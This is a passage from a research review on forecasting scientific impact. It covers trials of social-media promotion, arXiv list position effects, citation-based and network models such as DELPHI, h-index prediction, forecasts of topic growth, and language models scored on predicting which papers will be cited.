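Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted the song experiment to research papers, with AI agents as the readers. Each of 1,000 agents saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and chose which to read in full. Half of the agents could see what earlier agents in their community had chosen. These agents picked an average of 14.3 papers each, compared with 17.3 for the others, and together they covered 73 papers instead of 90. The overall popularity rankings in the two groups were almost the same, so seeing earlier choices mostly reinforced favourites that the agents already shared.

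Chupilkin then credited randomly chosen papers with five selections before any agent arrived. Agents chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. The effect is large, but all the agents ran on one model, and each community had only ten of them, so five selections was a lot. The result matters for researchers who let AI systems choose their reading, but it is weak evidence about human readers.

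Human researchers also respond to exposure, although far less. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) studied scientists whom journals had invited to review a paper. Sending an invitation at a weekend affects whether the scientist engages with the email, but the timing should be unrelated to the paper's merit. The study used this variation to estimate that seeing the paper's details led a scientist to cite its corresponding author 0.02 to 0.03 more times a year. At that rate, reaching 100 relevant experts would bring the author two or three extra citations a year. A public list would probably have less effect per reader, because journals choose whom to invite and address them personally.

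### Trials of promotion on social media

Several teams have run randomised trials that promoted some papers on Twitter and not others. Luc and colleagues (2021) reported the largest gain. They randomly chose half of 112 papers from two heart and chest surgery journals. A network of surgeons with about 53,000 combined followers then tweeted the chosen papers over two weeks. After a year, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

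The publishing consultant Phil Davis questioned the result in *Intention to Tweet* (2020), pointing out that the paper did not name the source of its citation counts. For *Tweeting Study Yields No Benefit* (2020), he rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in an earlier paper by the same team. About 2.4 years after publication, the tweeted papers had 5.5 citations on average and the others 4.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team had said it used only original research, but the list included three reviews and 16 editorials.

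Luc and two co-authors stood by their data but declined to share it. They replied that citation counts taken after 2.4 years cannot test a result measured after one year. This objection is reasonable up to a point, because the untweeted papers could have caught up by then. But Davis (2020) counted citations year by year in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* and found no advantage for the tweeted papers at any point. Without the original data, the reported gain is poor evidence that tweeting increases citations.

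A trial of 694 cardiology papers reported a 43% gain in citations in its preliminary results and 12% in its final ones. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fill in the Blank Leads to More Citations* (2022) estimated that the trial had only a 15% chance of detecting a real difference of one citation per paper. Small trials often exaggerate the effects they detect, which could explain the drop. The final paper gave a narrow range of uncertainty, from 8% to 15%. Davis (2022), in *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance*, traced this to a statistical model that assumes the variance of citation counts equals their mean, although real counts vary far more. He applied a more suitable model to the same data and got an estimate of 13%, with a range from −5% to 33%.

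Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, designed their trial to resemble how scientists normally tweet. Eleven scientists, who averaged about 15,000 followers, each took one journal in their field. In each of ten rounds, the coordinator picked five recent articles from that journal at random, and the scientist tweeted one and left the other four as controls. This produced 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

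In the five journals with download data, readers downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database (8.6 against 8.0) and 12% more in another (13.4 against 12.0). Neither difference was statistically significant.

Branch and colleagues also review the earlier trials, and *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports another trial. The table uses Davis's reanalyses for the surgery and cardiology trials.

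| Field | Papers | Citations counted after | Difference for promoted papers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | 2 years | +13% | 0.70 |
| Heart and chest surgery | 112 | 2.4 years | +12% | 0.47 |
| Cardiology | 694 | 2 years | +13% | 0.17 |
| Headache research | 48 | 2 years | +11% to +19%, depending on database | 0.18 to 0.04 |
| Life sciences | 550 | 3 years | +7% to +12%, depending on database | 0.26 to 0.16 |
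| Neurosurgery | 177 | 2 years | −25% | 0.25 |

A further trial with 162 papers, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, found a median of one citation in both groups after about a year.

Most of these differences could be due to chance, but five of the six point to a gain of roughly 10%. The trials make a large effect unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible. Branch and colleagues conclude that the scientific literature appears to resist attempts to game attention on social media, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. They calculate that a trial would have needed 330 to 770 tweeted papers for effects of the size they observed to reach significance. A trial of that size would still have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, so a reliable one would need roughly twice as many papers.

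The treatment was also weak. Each tweet in the life sciences trial brought 18 clicks on average, and many of those who clicked were probably members of the public, who do not write papers. The headache trial, which added press releases, graphics, news outlets and several other platforms, produced the highest estimates, but it had only 24 papers in each group. Önder (2023), which was not a randomised trial, estimated a larger effect in economics. It used the timing of columns on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, and found that being tweeted at least once raised a paper's citations by 16% to 25%. That estimate depends on the timing affecting citations only through Twitter.

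### Position in a daily list

Researchers in physics and astronomy post new papers on the preprint server arXiv, which announces them every weekday in a list ordered by time of submission. Only the first two entries fit on a standard screen. Dietrich (2007, *The Importance of Being First*) found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list later received about twice as many citations as those further down, although nothing showed a paper's position after that day.

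Some authors aim for the top by submitting just after the daily deadline, so the difference could reflect their confidence in their best work. To isolate the effect of visibility, Haque and Ginsparg (2009) used submission times to separate these authors from those who reached the top by accident, for example on a day when few others had submitted early. They compared the median citations of papers in first place with those of papers lower down:

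| Subject | All papers in first place | Papers there by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% |
| High-energy physics, theory | +50% | +38% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | +100% | +71% |

These are natural experiments, which rely on an accident that resembles random assignment. In a randomized trial, the experimenter decides at random which papers get attention, so the groups differ only by chance. Positions on arXiv were not assigned at random, and Haque and Ginsparg had to infer each author's intentions from the submission time. Some authors they classed as indifferent to position may have been aiming for the top, and the days on which a late paper could reach first place may have been unusual in other ways. The astrophysics figure also rests on only 147 papers classed as reaching the top by accident.

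*Last but not Least* (2010) strengthens the case that visibility increases citations. Papers near the end of the daily list also gained readers and citations, and some readers view the list in reverse order. Few authors would have aimed for the bottom. Haque and Ginsparg also describe a study which found that journal articles that a newspaper covered later received more citations. During a strike, the newspaper prepared stories that never reached readers, and the articles in those stories showed no such gain. The journalists' choice of articles therefore did not explain the extra citations.

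The effects on arXiv are much larger than those in the Twitter trials. Some of the gap may come from hidden differences between papers, but the audiences also differ. The daily list reaches many of the specialists who might cite a paper when they are looking for new work. Reaching more readers does not always increase citations. In a randomised trial cited by Haque and Ginsparg, making papers free to read increased downloads but not citations a year later.

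### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

A published list of promising papers also directs attention, so it may cause part of the success it predicts. The lognormal distribution of citations gives a rough idea of how much this could inflate a score. Suppose someone picks papers at random, and publishing the list raises their citations by a fraction b. If success means reaching the top 5%, and the variance on the logarithmic scale is 1.3, then

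chance of success = 1 − Φ(1.645 − ln(1 + b) ÷ 1.14)

A 10% boost in citations, about what the Twitter trials suggest, raises a randomly picked paper's chance of success from 5% to 5.9%, a lift of 1.2. A 44% boost, as for accidental first place in astrophysics, raises it to 9.3%, a lift of 1.9. The list would appear to have nearly doubled the success rate of random picks, although its author had no skill. To produce a lift of 6 through attention alone, the list would have to multiply each listed paper's citations by about 3.6. Attention on the scale of these studies could therefore explain a modest record but not a very strong one. A prize or a large grant might have a bigger effect, since it brings money and status as well as readers.

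One remedy is to seal the list until scoring. The forecaster can publish only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the list. When the forecaster releases the list, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nothing has changed. The forecaster must also declare in advance how many lists exist, since someone who sealed twenty could reveal only the best. Sealing keeps the list from influencing readers, but also makes it useless to them until its release. Sealing also fails if the forecaster acts on the list, for example by funding the people it names.

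Another remedy is to flag a set of papers and announce a random half of them. The two halves then measure different things:

- Forecasting skill = success rate of unannounced flagged papers ÷ base rate
- Effect of the announcement = success rate of announced papers − success rate of unannounced flagged papers

Suppose 30% of the announced papers succeed, 25% of the unannounced ones do, and the base rate is 5%. The forecaster's lift is 5, because the unannounced papers succeed at five times the base rate, and the announcement added five percentage points. Fifty unannounced papers would be enough to show that the forecaster had skill, but reliably detecting the announcement's effect would take about 1,250 papers in each half. The estimate of that effect would also be too high if the announced papers drew readers away from the unannounced ones.

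No published work appears to have used either remedy to score a list of promising research. The Twitter trials randomised promotion but did not test forecasts, and Branch and colleagues excluded papers that the journals were already highlighting. The newspaper strike came closest to a sealed list, because the journalists had made their choices but almost nobody saw them.

Dietrich and some users of the daily arXiv list suggested randomising its order. Others objected that this would serve readers poorly, because authors are good judges of their own work. In the astrophysics data, papers submitted just after the deadline had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers whose authors seemed indifferent to their position. The same objection applies to withholding half of a good list of promising papers, since readers would lose useful advice during the experiment.

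## Statistical predictions tested on older papers

In a retrospective test, the method uses only records that existed at a chosen date, such as the end of 2005. It computes measurable properties of each paper, called features, from these records, such as its citation count, its journal or its authors' earlier success. A statistical model then uses the features to make a prediction.

The model should also learn only from outcomes that a forecaster could have known at the time. At the end of 2005, ten-year outcomes existed only for papers from 1995 or earlier. Randomly splitting papers from all years into a training set and a test set is easier, but it lets the model learn from outcomes that came after the forecast date.

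### Early citations

A paper's early citation count is the simplest strong predictor of its later citations. In *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) counted the citations to papers published in 1999 at the end of each year through 2008, excluding self-citations. The table shows the correlation between the early counts and the 2008 total, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

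| Citations counted by the end of | Biochemistry and molecular biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, the year of publication | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 2000 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 2001 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 2002 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 2004 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Correlations in mathematics lag those in biochemistry by a year or two. After two years, mathematics papers averaged only 0.5 citations, compared with 7.3 in biochemistry, and it is hard to distinguish papers by citation count when the count is usually zero or one. Biochemistry had the strongest correlations of the seven fields that Waltman and colleagues examined, so most fields probably fall between it and mathematics.

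These are cumulative totals again, which makes the later rows look better than they should, because by the end of 2004 the average biochemistry paper already had 62% of its 2008 total.

Researchers disagree about how many years of citations are needed to predict a paper's long-term total. *Predicting long-term publication impact through a combination of early citations* (2019) concludes that three years are acceptable on average. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes a study of Italian publications that found two or three years enough in every field except mathematics. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013), however, cites work that found low correlations between short-term citation counts and totals after 31 years, and even lower ones for highly cited papers.

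Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the forecast, since papers' rankings have far more time to change over 31 years. Prediction errors also matter less for comparing universities, where they can be averaged over thousands of papers, than for choosing 50 papers, which depends on getting individual cases right. Early citation counts are least accurate for papers with few or no early citations. These made up 77% of the papers in the 2019 study in their year of publication and about 14% after three years.

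### Delayed recognition

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for sleeping beauties, the papers that win recognition late, among 22 million papers covering more than a century. Earlier researchers had chosen their own cutoffs for how long a paper must sleep and how many citations it must then receive. Ke and colleagues replaced the cutoffs with a score that they call the beauty coefficient:

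B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) ÷ max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, and ℓₜ is the height in that year of a straight line from the paper's citation count in its publication year to its count in its peak year. The sum runs up to the peak year. A paper whose yearly citations climb steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years follows the line exactly and scores 0. A paper with no citations until year ten, when it receives 20, scores 90. If that paper had received five citations a year from year one through year nine, it would score only 9.

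The highest score went to a 1906 paper on adsorption, the way molecules stick to surfaces, whose citations took off in 2002. A 1958 paper on how to make graphitic oxide came second. Its citations took off in 2007, a few years after researchers found a practical way to make the related material graphene. Edwin Wilson's 1927 paper, which introduced the Wilson interval, received little attention for more than 70 years.

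Many of the late citations came from outside the original field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Even an expert would have struggled to predict these citations, because a paper's importance depended on what researchers in another field would later need.

Estimates of how often papers gain recognition late differ because the definitions differ. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an older estimate of 1.3 per 10,000 papers. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance at about one in 1,000 for a paper with few or no citations in its first five years. Ke and colleagues argue that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because scores vary continuously, with no gap between sleepers and ordinary papers. Extreme cases can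 still be very rare. The score also favours old papers whose citations peaked recently, because it rises with the height of the peak and there are now many more papers that can cite them. Thirteen of the top 15 awoke between 1994 and 2007.

Sleeping beauties, papers that attract little notice for years before becoming influential, count as failures if they are still overlooked when a forecast is scored. At a rate of one in 1,000 papers, they hardly affect a forecaster's precision or recall for the top 5% of papers after ten years. They matter much more to someone looking for the few papers of greatest lasting influence, because a model trained on five-year or ten-year outcomes will rank them low.

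### Journals, co-authors and early citers

A new paper has no citations, so forecasters usually use its journal's impact factor, the average number of citations the journal's recent articles receive. The 2019 study found that the impact factor improves predictions only during the first two years, after which a paper's own citations make it redundant. It may be more useful in fields where citations arrive slowly. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) describes earlier research in which impact factors outperformed early citations in some fields, particularly mathematics and computer science.

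Predictions can also use co-authorship, which is known from the start. In *Predicting Scientific Success Based on Coauthorship Networks*, Sarigöl, Pfitzner and colleagues (2014) built a network of computer scientists, linking those who had written papers together during the previous two years. They measured how central each paper's authors were in four standard ways, including the number of co-authors and how often an author lies on the shortest path between two others. From these measures, they tried to identify the papers that would be in the top 10% by citations after five years.

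A simple rule that flagged a paper if one of its authors was in the top 10% on a single measure had 22% precision and 21% recall. Requiring a top-10% author on all four measures raised precision to 36% but cut recall to 15%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 60% precision and 18% recall using the network measures, the number of co-authors and the number of authors cited. On 36,000 papers, that amounts to about 1,080 flagged papers, of which about 650 succeeded. This success rate is six times that of papers picked at random (a lift of 6).

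The result is impressive for a method that doesn't use the papers' content, but the test was lenient. Sarigöl and colleagues relied on the random forest's internal error estimate and did not test the method on a separate set of later papers. They also collected the papers through 1,000 authors drawn from the 20,000 that a database ranked highest in computer science. That ranking used citation records that included the authors' later success, so the sample was selected partly with information that would not have been available at the time of a real forecast.

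Once a paper has its first few citations, a forecaster can also look at who made them. *Understanding the Impact of Early Citers on Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2017) found that papers tended to receive more later citations when their early citers were better cited themselves, at least among early citers with modest citation counts. This relationship weakened over time.

Shi, Kong and colleagues, in *Discoverers in scientific citation data*, looked for researchers with a record of citing future successes early. Their data covered 593,443 physics papers. In one version of the method, they took the first five citations that each paper received within a year and checked whether the paper was in the top 1% after three years. About 7.6% of these early citations went to such papers. A researcher who made ten early citations would therefore average about 0.8 successes by chance, and needed six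 to pass the statistical test. Of the 72,931 researchers in that version, 124 passed, and Shi and colleagues called them discoverers.

They repeated this with 500 combinations of settings and counted anyone who passed under at least one as a discoverer. This gave about 900 discoverers a year but probably included more people who were just lucky. They then tested whether the discoverers' choices kept succeeding. From 1990 to 2006, discoverers were the first to cite 13,157 papers, and 368 of these reached the top 1% after ten years, a precision of 2.8%. The lift was 2.9, compared with about 2.3 for papers first cited by researchers with a high h-index.

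Discoverers might have made papers successful by drawing attention to them. Shi and colleagues checked this by counting how many later papers cited both the new paper and the discoverer's paper that had cited it first. Most cited only the new paper, so copying from the discoverer's reference list explains little of the effect. A more likely problem is that researchers in a fast-growing branch of physics will cite many future successes just by citing other work in that branch. The study also didn't test whether discoverers' citations predict success better than the obvious baseline, a paper's own early citation count.

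### DELPHI

The best-known attempt to combine many features is DELPHI, short for Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact. James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published it in 2021. Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021) reported that DELPHI had analysed almost 1.7 million biotechnology papers.

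Weis and Jacobson, in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, built a network from papers published in 42 journals between 1980 and 2019. The network has 7.8 million nodes, including papers, authors and institutions, joined by 201 million links. They used it to calculate features for each paper and tracked how those features changed from year to year. The idea is that two papers with equal citations may have different prospects if one is spreading to new groups of researchers and the other is circulating among the same few.

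The study counted a paper as successful if it ranked in the top 5% on "time-rescaled node centrality" five years after publication. Centrality measures how important a paper's position in the network is, and the rescaling adjusts for age so that older papers have no automatic advantage. The top 5% of papers accounted for over 35% of the total on this measure.

In the main retrospective test, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014 on a list made by experts, although MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* reported that it found all 20. With 20 cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from 76% to 99%. The result does not measure false alarms, since a tool that flagged every paper would also have found all 20. The experts made the list after the technologies had become famous, and some of the papers behind them probably attracted attention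 immediately.

The comparison with citations is more useful to a funder. According to MIT News, DELPHI found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation cutoff would miss. But a paper counts as high-impact here if it has a high position in a network, and DELPHI's features describe that same network, while citation counts measure something different. A fairer baseline would rank papers by their current score on the outcome measure.

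DELPHI also met public criticism. Nature titled its news report *Frosty reception for algorithm* (2021), and Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* described artificial intelligence as "in the firing line" for such predictions. Weis himself warned that a model could rely on an author's citation count or institution, which would undermine his aim of finding good research from little-known groups.

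The choice of journals limits DELPHI's ability to find hidden gems. The 42 journals include *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and every paper DELPHI considered had already passed the editors of a well-known journal. Papers in obscure journals were not in the data, so DELPHI could not identify them.

Weis and Jacobson also published a list of 2018 papers that they expected to reach the top 5%. They trained a model on data up to 2017 and gave it the new papers' features from 2018 and 2019. The abstract gives the number of papers as 50, but the table has 53, and its caption describes them as a sample of those DELPHI identified. The list includes a DNA nanorobot for treating cancer, a lithium-oxygen battery and a neural network for planning chemical syntheses.

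These forecasts were for 2023, but no published check of them has been found. A high success rate would be hard to interpret because, by the 2019 count in the table, the median paper on the list already had 140 citations and 35 of the 53 had at least 100. A useful check would compare the listed papers with an equal number of 2018 papers from the same journals, chosen by their citations in 2019. The list was not published until 2021, so the public forecast covered two years rather than five.

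### The dispute over the h-index

In 2012 Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording published a formula for predicting a scientist's future h-index. Its five inputs were the scientist's current h-index, number of papers, years since first paper, number of different journals published in and number of papers in high-impact journals. Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) reported that the formula was more than twice as accurate as the h-index alone for life scientists. The sample was narrow, with neuroscientists making up 3,085 of the 3,293 scientists, according to KDnuggets' *Predicting If Scientists Will Become Stars* (2012).

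Penner and colleagues applied this approach to prominent physicists and biologists of all career ages together, and R² was about 0.75 even for predictions 15 years ahead. They then showed how a high R² can arise without any ability to predict.

Suppose a scientist's h-index rises each year by a random amount that has nothing to do with earlier years. After t years it is the sum of t random increases. A further d years later, it is the sum of those same increases and d new ones. The correlation between the two totals is √(t ÷ (t + d)), and squaring it gives

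R² = t ÷ (t + d)

A five-year forecast for scientists ten years into their careers would have an R² of 0.67, even though the past doesn't help predict the next increase. A ten-year forecast for those three years in would have an R² of 0.23. The formula therefore also partly explains why forecasts seem to work better for older scientists.

Penner and colleagues checked this by building artificial careers from yearly increases drawn at random from real ones. A simple model predicted the artificial careers even better than the full formula predicted real careers. R² was also high when they shuffled papers among scientists, keeping only the number each had published per year. They point out that a stock market index's level today likewise correlates strongly with its level 100 days from now, but that does not help anyone predict the return.

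Predictions of only the increase in the h-index were substantially less accurate. Their accuracy was much lower for young scientists, including 100 assistant professors at leading American physics departments, than for prominent ones. This is a serious weakness because hiring committees mostly need forecasts for young scientists.

A committee also cares more about the papers a candidate has yet to write than about new citations to old ones. Mazloumian's *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact* (2012) separated the two and found that citations to existing papers were predictable but citations to future papers hardly were. Penner and colleagues did find a low but significant correlation between physicists' work in separate five-year periods, when they counted only the papers from each period and the citations those papers received within it. But their physicists were already successful, and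 the correlation was much smaller among young researchers.

More elaborate models can have the same problem. *Predictive analysis of multiple future scientific impacts by embedding a heterogeneous network* tried to predict which scientists would be in the top 0.1% by h-index. The network model's AUC was 0.969, compared with 0.852 for a simple rule that named the scientists already in that group. Yet both methods had 75.7% precision and 73.9% recall. The gap in AUC is partly an artefact, because the simple rule gives only a yes or no, and a yes-or-no rule with 73.9% recall cannot have an AUC above 0.87.

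### Forecasting which topics will grow

Funders may care more about which research areas are about to expand than about individual papers. In *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (2016), McKeown, Daume and colleagues predicted the spread of technical terms. Using papers published between 1997 and 2003, their system predicted that "microRNA" would become prominent in 2004–2007 and that "rewiring" would not. Features from the full text of 3.8 million articles gave better predictions than 48 million records of authors, journals and citations, and combining the two worked best. The text features included how authors described the work they cited, which a citation count leaves out.

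Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, made forecasts for nearly all of science. They used citation links to group tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities, each centred on a specific problem. They counted a community's growth as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year over the next three years. They measured growth from the community's earlier peak so that recovery from a dip would not count.

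Their score combines four indicators, each rescaled to a common unit:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × youth of papers + 0.100 × shift to newer references + 0.113 × papers in top journals

The first indicator, stage, is highest when a community's share of papers peaks in the forecast year. The second is high when most of the community's papers from the past decade are recent. The third rises when authors cite newer work than they used to, and the last counts the year's papers in 250 leading journals.

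The team borrowed its standard of accuracy from weather forecasting. A forecaster who predicts major storms three days ahead is right about one time in three and misses about half the storms. With hits, false alarms and misses, this can be written as a single number:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

One hit, two false alarms and one miss give 25%, which Klavans and colleagues took as their target. For 2014, their older grouping of papers met the target in six of nine fields. These are four of the nine, limited to communities with at least 20 papers that year:

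| Field | Communities | Grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 42.9% | 64.5% | 8 |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 42.1% | 62.2% | 12 |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35.4% | 51.3% | 17 |
| Civics (law, politics, economics) | 4,473 | 155 | 19.7% | 29.7% | 6 |

Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing communities grew exceptionally, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. These results are much better than those of most paper-level forecasts, but the test had two advantages that a real forecaster would lack. Klavans and colleagues flagged 1.5 times as many communities as turned out to grow, a number nobody could have known in 2014. They also chose the weights in the score using the outcomes of the 2013 and 2014 forecasts, so the 2014 results come partly from data used to tune the method. The second advantage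 probably matters little, because there were only four weights and over 160,000 cases.

Much of the success comes from predicting that young, growing topics will keep growing. In the 2013 data, 18% of the communities that were at their peak went on to exceptional growth, compared with about 4% of all communities. A forecaster using that fact alone would have had a lift of about 4 and found 82% of the communities that grew exceptionally. The full score had a lift of about 9 across all nine fields in 2014, so the extra indicators add a good deal.

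Klavans and colleagues also describe a subtle form of leakage. The grouping uses later citations, so the boundaries of a community on the 2014 map may depend on papers from 2018. They estimate that fewer than 1% of papers a year would move between communities for this reason, but they did not measure the effect on accuracy. In the older grouping, which used papers up to 2012, accuracy dropped sharply for forecasts from 2010 to 2012 and then recovered, and they couldn't explain why.

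### Limits of testing on the past

A successful retrospective test can't show that the pattern it found in old records will last. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* asks whether its own approach, which fits a model to older papers, would still work for papers from 2013. The h-index's correlation with awards, for example, has weakened. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* compared scientists' rankings by h-index with their rankings by awards five years later. The average rank correlation fell from 0.32 for rankings made in 2004 to 0.24 for those made in 2014. The correlation for a version that divides credit among co-authors fell less, from 0.36 to 0.33.

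Published accuracy can also depend on how many versions of a method the researchers tried. They can see the results before settling on the features, the cutoff for success and the years to test. A separate test set helps only if they look at it once. Readers usually learn only about the version that worked. A forecast that names its papers in advance, as Newman's did, cannot be adjusted once the outcome is known.

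The records leave out research that was never published. A funder using one of these models would have to judge proposals, but the models were trained on finished papers that had already passed peer review. Their accuracy on papers is weak evidence that they could choose between two projects that have not begun.

If funders adopted such a model, scientists would have a reason to seek out central co-authors or move into growing topics, which could raise their scores without improving their work. Sarigöl and colleagues warn that widespread use of automated predictions could badly damage scientific culture. Tests on old papers cannot measure how much scientists would change their behaviour, because those papers were written when there was no such score to raise.

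## Language models that predict impact from a paper's text

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether language models can forecast a paper's influence from its title and abstract, which are available before it has any citations, sometimes with a few bibliographic details added. *Impact4Cast*, an earlier project by Gu and Krenn, tried to forecast the impact of ideas that nobody had published yet, using a network of concepts from 21 million papers instead of a language model.

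The simplest design is to ask a general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to score a paper. Researchers can also convert the text into a list of numbers and train a small separate program to predict the outcome from those numbers. A third option is to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on papers with known outcomes.

### Asking a general model

In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026) asked three general models to score 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015. The models were given each paper's title, abstract and details such as its authors and funding. The researchers compared the scores with the number of patent citations each paper had received by January 2026, at least ten years after publication. The most accurate scores came from asking GPT-5-mini to rate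 a paper's likely patent impact after ten years on a scale from 0 to 100.

To test the scores, the researchers divided the range of scores and the range of patent impact into three equal intervals each. Papers in the top interval for score were 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen papers to be in the top interval for patent impact, and they included 55.9% of all the papers in that interval. A different prompt asked about five features that make research useful to inventors, such as whether others could implement the method. With that prompt, the high-scoring papers included 89.0% of the high-impact papers, but only because many more papers received high scores.

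Random selection is an easy baseline to beat, and GPT-5-mini could have beaten it partly by picking out papers in fields that attract patents. The rank correlation between the ten-year scores and patent citations was 0.49 within pharmacology but only 0.06 within business and management. Across fields, the correlation between average scores and average patent citations was 0.90. Ranking papers by the past patent record of their field or journal would have been a harder baseline.

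The lift of 10.6 may also not apply to biotechnology as a whole. Tao and colleagues included every paper they found with a patent citation but only 20,000 of the 463,573 without one. They corrected for this when they calculated correlations, but they don't mention correcting the lift.

### Training a predictor on text turned into numbers

Alex Li and Joseph Jacobson, who co-created DELPHI, built *MIRAI* from nearly three million arXiv papers. An existing language model converts each paper's title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network then uses the embedding and the publication date to predict the paper's citations or PageRank one to five years later.

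The network was trained to predict the influence of papers from early 2021 using only outcomes known by then, such as five-year outcomes for papers published in 2013–2015 and one-year outcomes for papers published as late as April 2020. The rank correlation between its predictions and the papers' actual five-year outcomes was 0.62 for citations and 0.47 for PageRank. PageRank is probably harder to predict because it also depends on how well cited the citing papers become.

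Li and Jacobson also compared MIRAI with two general models on 62,555 papers from early 2024, using citations after two years:

| Model | Rank correlation | Average precision for the top 5% | Share of all citations in its top 5% of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAI | 0.58 | 0.43 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.18 | 23.4% |
| Hermes 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 18.8% |

Average precision is the precision at each success on a ranked list, averaged over all the successes. A random ranking would score about 0.05.

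MIRAI's lead over the general models is large, but it predicts raw citation counts, which aren't adjusted for field. A predictor that gives machine-learning papers higher forecasts than geometry papers will rank papers fairly well without assessing any individual paper. The test also doesn't show how MIRAI compares with today's leading models, because Li and Jacobson had to choose models whose training data ended before 2024.

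### Fine-tuning on known outcomes

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period but had clearly different citation counts, which removed most of the advantage a model could get from recognising a paper's field. The model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, wrote out its reasoning and chose the one it expected to have more citations. Training gave a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and made rewarded answers more likely.

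The researchers presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 pairs, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model without this training, scored 81.6%.

A gap of about one percentage point on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers (87.5% against 83.5%). Fine-tuning therefore made a small model about as accurate as a leading one, but the test doesn't show that general models are bad at the task. The test also left out near-ties, as Zhu and colleagues did, which made it easier than choosing the best 50 papers from 2,000.

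*LLM4Impact* combines a language model with other information to predict a paper's citations over its first five years. It uses the paper's text, authors, venue, date and references, and learns how much weight to give each of these for a particular kind of paper. It was trained on 800,000 papers from 2005–2017 and tested on 500,000 from 2018–2020.

The average error, measured on the logarithm of one plus the citation count, was 0.786, compared with 0.844 for the best earlier system, a fine-tuned language model called NAIP. This is a 7% improvement, but it means a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.786) instead of 2.3 (e^0.844). For a paper that went on to receive ten citations, an error of 2.2 times means a forecast of about 4 or about 23. The improvement would rarely change a decision about a single paper. The comparison also did not include a simple rule, such as predicting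 the average for the paper's journal and field.

The text improved the predictions. Retraining the system without its language model raised the average error by 12.9%, whereas removing the citation network raised it by 4.2%.

### Judging research ideas against human experts

Researchers and funders often have to choose between ideas before anyone has written a paper. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained to predict which of two AI methods would do better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). Benchmark results show whether an idea works rather than how influential it becomes, but they are available much sooner than citations.

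The system combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool that searched earlier papers. After training on 6,000 past comparisons, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right on about half, and giving other general models the same search tool did not help them much.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the comparisons. Their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%), which suggests that the task is very hard. The system was right on 29 (64.4%), but its lead over the experts is uncertain because 45 comparisons give wide 95% intervals (35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system). The best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would have scored 60%.

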